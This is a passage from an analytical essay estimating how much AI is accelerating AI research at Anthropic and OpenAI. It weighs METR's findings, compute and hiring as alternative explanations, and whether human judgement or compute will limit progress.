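| Kwa, using Greenblatt's exponents | 3.5x | 2.9x |
| Greenblatt's own guess | 5x | 3.9x |
| AI Futures Model, as Greenblatt understands it | 8x | 5.8x |
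| Anthropic, as Greenblatt reads its statement | 40x | 23x |

The last three estimates come from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Greenblatt was very sceptical of Anthropic's claim that doubling the pace would take about ten times the uplift the company observed.

The 1.8x comes from an outside attempt to measure the acceleration. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data, including headcount. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, which means AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast.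 That fits Kwa's 2.5x uplift fairly well on the first row, given that uplift has probably risen since the spring, but very badly on the last row.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of this speedup varies from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4x when other developers' models are included. Outsiders can't determine which figure is right because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's public report in August said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator, using figures from the private version of that report.

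Faster hiring probably doesn't explain the acceleration. Anthropic's total staff kept growing at about the same rate, and steady growth can't by itself cause an acceleration. Research staff could have grown faster than the total, but the company's job postings suggest otherwise.

Growth in compute is a more serious alternative explanation for the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it, but labs also use compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers suddenly get more done has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute to test their ideas. Allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half. The incentive is real, but it doesn't show how much experiment compute Anthropic actually added. AI also arguably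 deserves some credit for the extra compute if the company bought it only because AI had made researchers more productive.

### The case that human headcount will soon stop mattering

On one view, automated researchers will soon outnumber people by so much that forecasts of human hiring will matter little. The supply of AI labour is growing faster than any lab can hire. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year. If OpenAI's agents grew at that rate while its research staff doubled every year, the ratio of agent work to human work would rise from about 3 to 1 in August 2026 to 16 to 1 two years later. Chan and colleagues estimate that after full automation, one developer could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers.

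In METR's model, people still control the pace even when the supply of AI labour is unlimited, so the view also needs AI to take over the judgement that people now supply. There is some evidence that this has begun. Anthropic looked at 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked its models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the suggestions of November 2025's best model 51% of the time and those of April 2026's best model 64% of the time. Anthropic chose moments when people had gone wrong, so the improvement over five months is more informative than the percentages themselves, which don't show that Claude has better judgement than researchers in general.

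The AI Futures Project also cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste on tasks with checkable answers. If that carries over to ordinary research, taste may not remain the last human bottleneck for long. That is far from certain, because the most valuable research decisions often concern questions whose answers nobody can check for months.

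### People or compute as the bottleneck

People still make most of the decisions about what to do. OpenAI says its staff set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system. High-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of the text its agents produce, but this is weak evidence because an important decision can take few words. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, by users in many occupations. People typically made most of the planning decisions, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to carry out the plans. Claude also did more work per instruction for users who knew more about the subject, which suggests AI has so far increased the value of expertise.

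Checking the work also takes people. Human review of code has become a constraint at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and the company describes this as a case of Amdahl's law. Automated review may ease the constraint. In a retrospective test, Anthropic's automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, leaving the rest for people to find.

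Others expect compute to limit progress. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine replacing each employee with 30 AI copies that each thought 30 times as fast, a 900-fold increase in labour, while compute for experiments kept growing as usual. The researchers guessed that AI progress would be perhaps 2 to 20 times as fast. Most expected the time needed to run experiments to be the main constraint, and one said that experiments were already waiting for compute.

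If progress depends on labour raised to a constant power, these guesses imply an exponent between 0.10 and 0.44, so doubling labour would speed up progress by only 7% to 36%. That range is close to the one in METR's note, about 0.1 to 0.35. The match isn't strong confirmation, because the interviewees came from the interviewers' professional networks and were guessing in March 2024, before coding agents had become part of daily research. They also disagreed about how much more researchers could get from the available compute by designing better experiments.

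Labs are adding compute quickly, which weakens this constraint. In Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compute spending grows about 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI, though much of that spending goes to serving customers. Whether compute keeps up depends on how fast AI labour grows. In METR's simulations with rapid automation, each human or AI coder has much less compute in 2030 than today. In simulations that reach 99% automation around 2034 or 2035, compute per coder stays about the same. Compute is therefore most likely to limit research in the forecasts where AI labour grows fastest.

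Sceptics of rapid automation often mention the limits on research judgement and compute together, but the two have opposite implications for hiring, and AI agents strengthen both implications. An additional researcher with good judgement can now direct a team of agents, but also has to compete with thousands of agents for chips. The 2026 evidence fits a mix of the two limits, with people still limiting how much work can be chosen and checked, and compute increasingly limiting how many ideas they can test. Human headcount therefore probably still matters for forecasts of the next two or three years, but the number of people with good research judgement matters much more than the number of coders.

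### Have labs changed their hiring plans?

Total headcount can't show whether a lab has raised or cut its planned research hiring because of AI, since many of the new jobs are outside research. A lab could also hire more researchers than it had planned because its revenue rose.

In at least one small case, AI took over part of a team's work, a change that the team's headcount would not have shown. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers troubleshoot their experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 as researchers took their problems to agents instead. One team stopped holding the sessions and now spends the time improving its systems.
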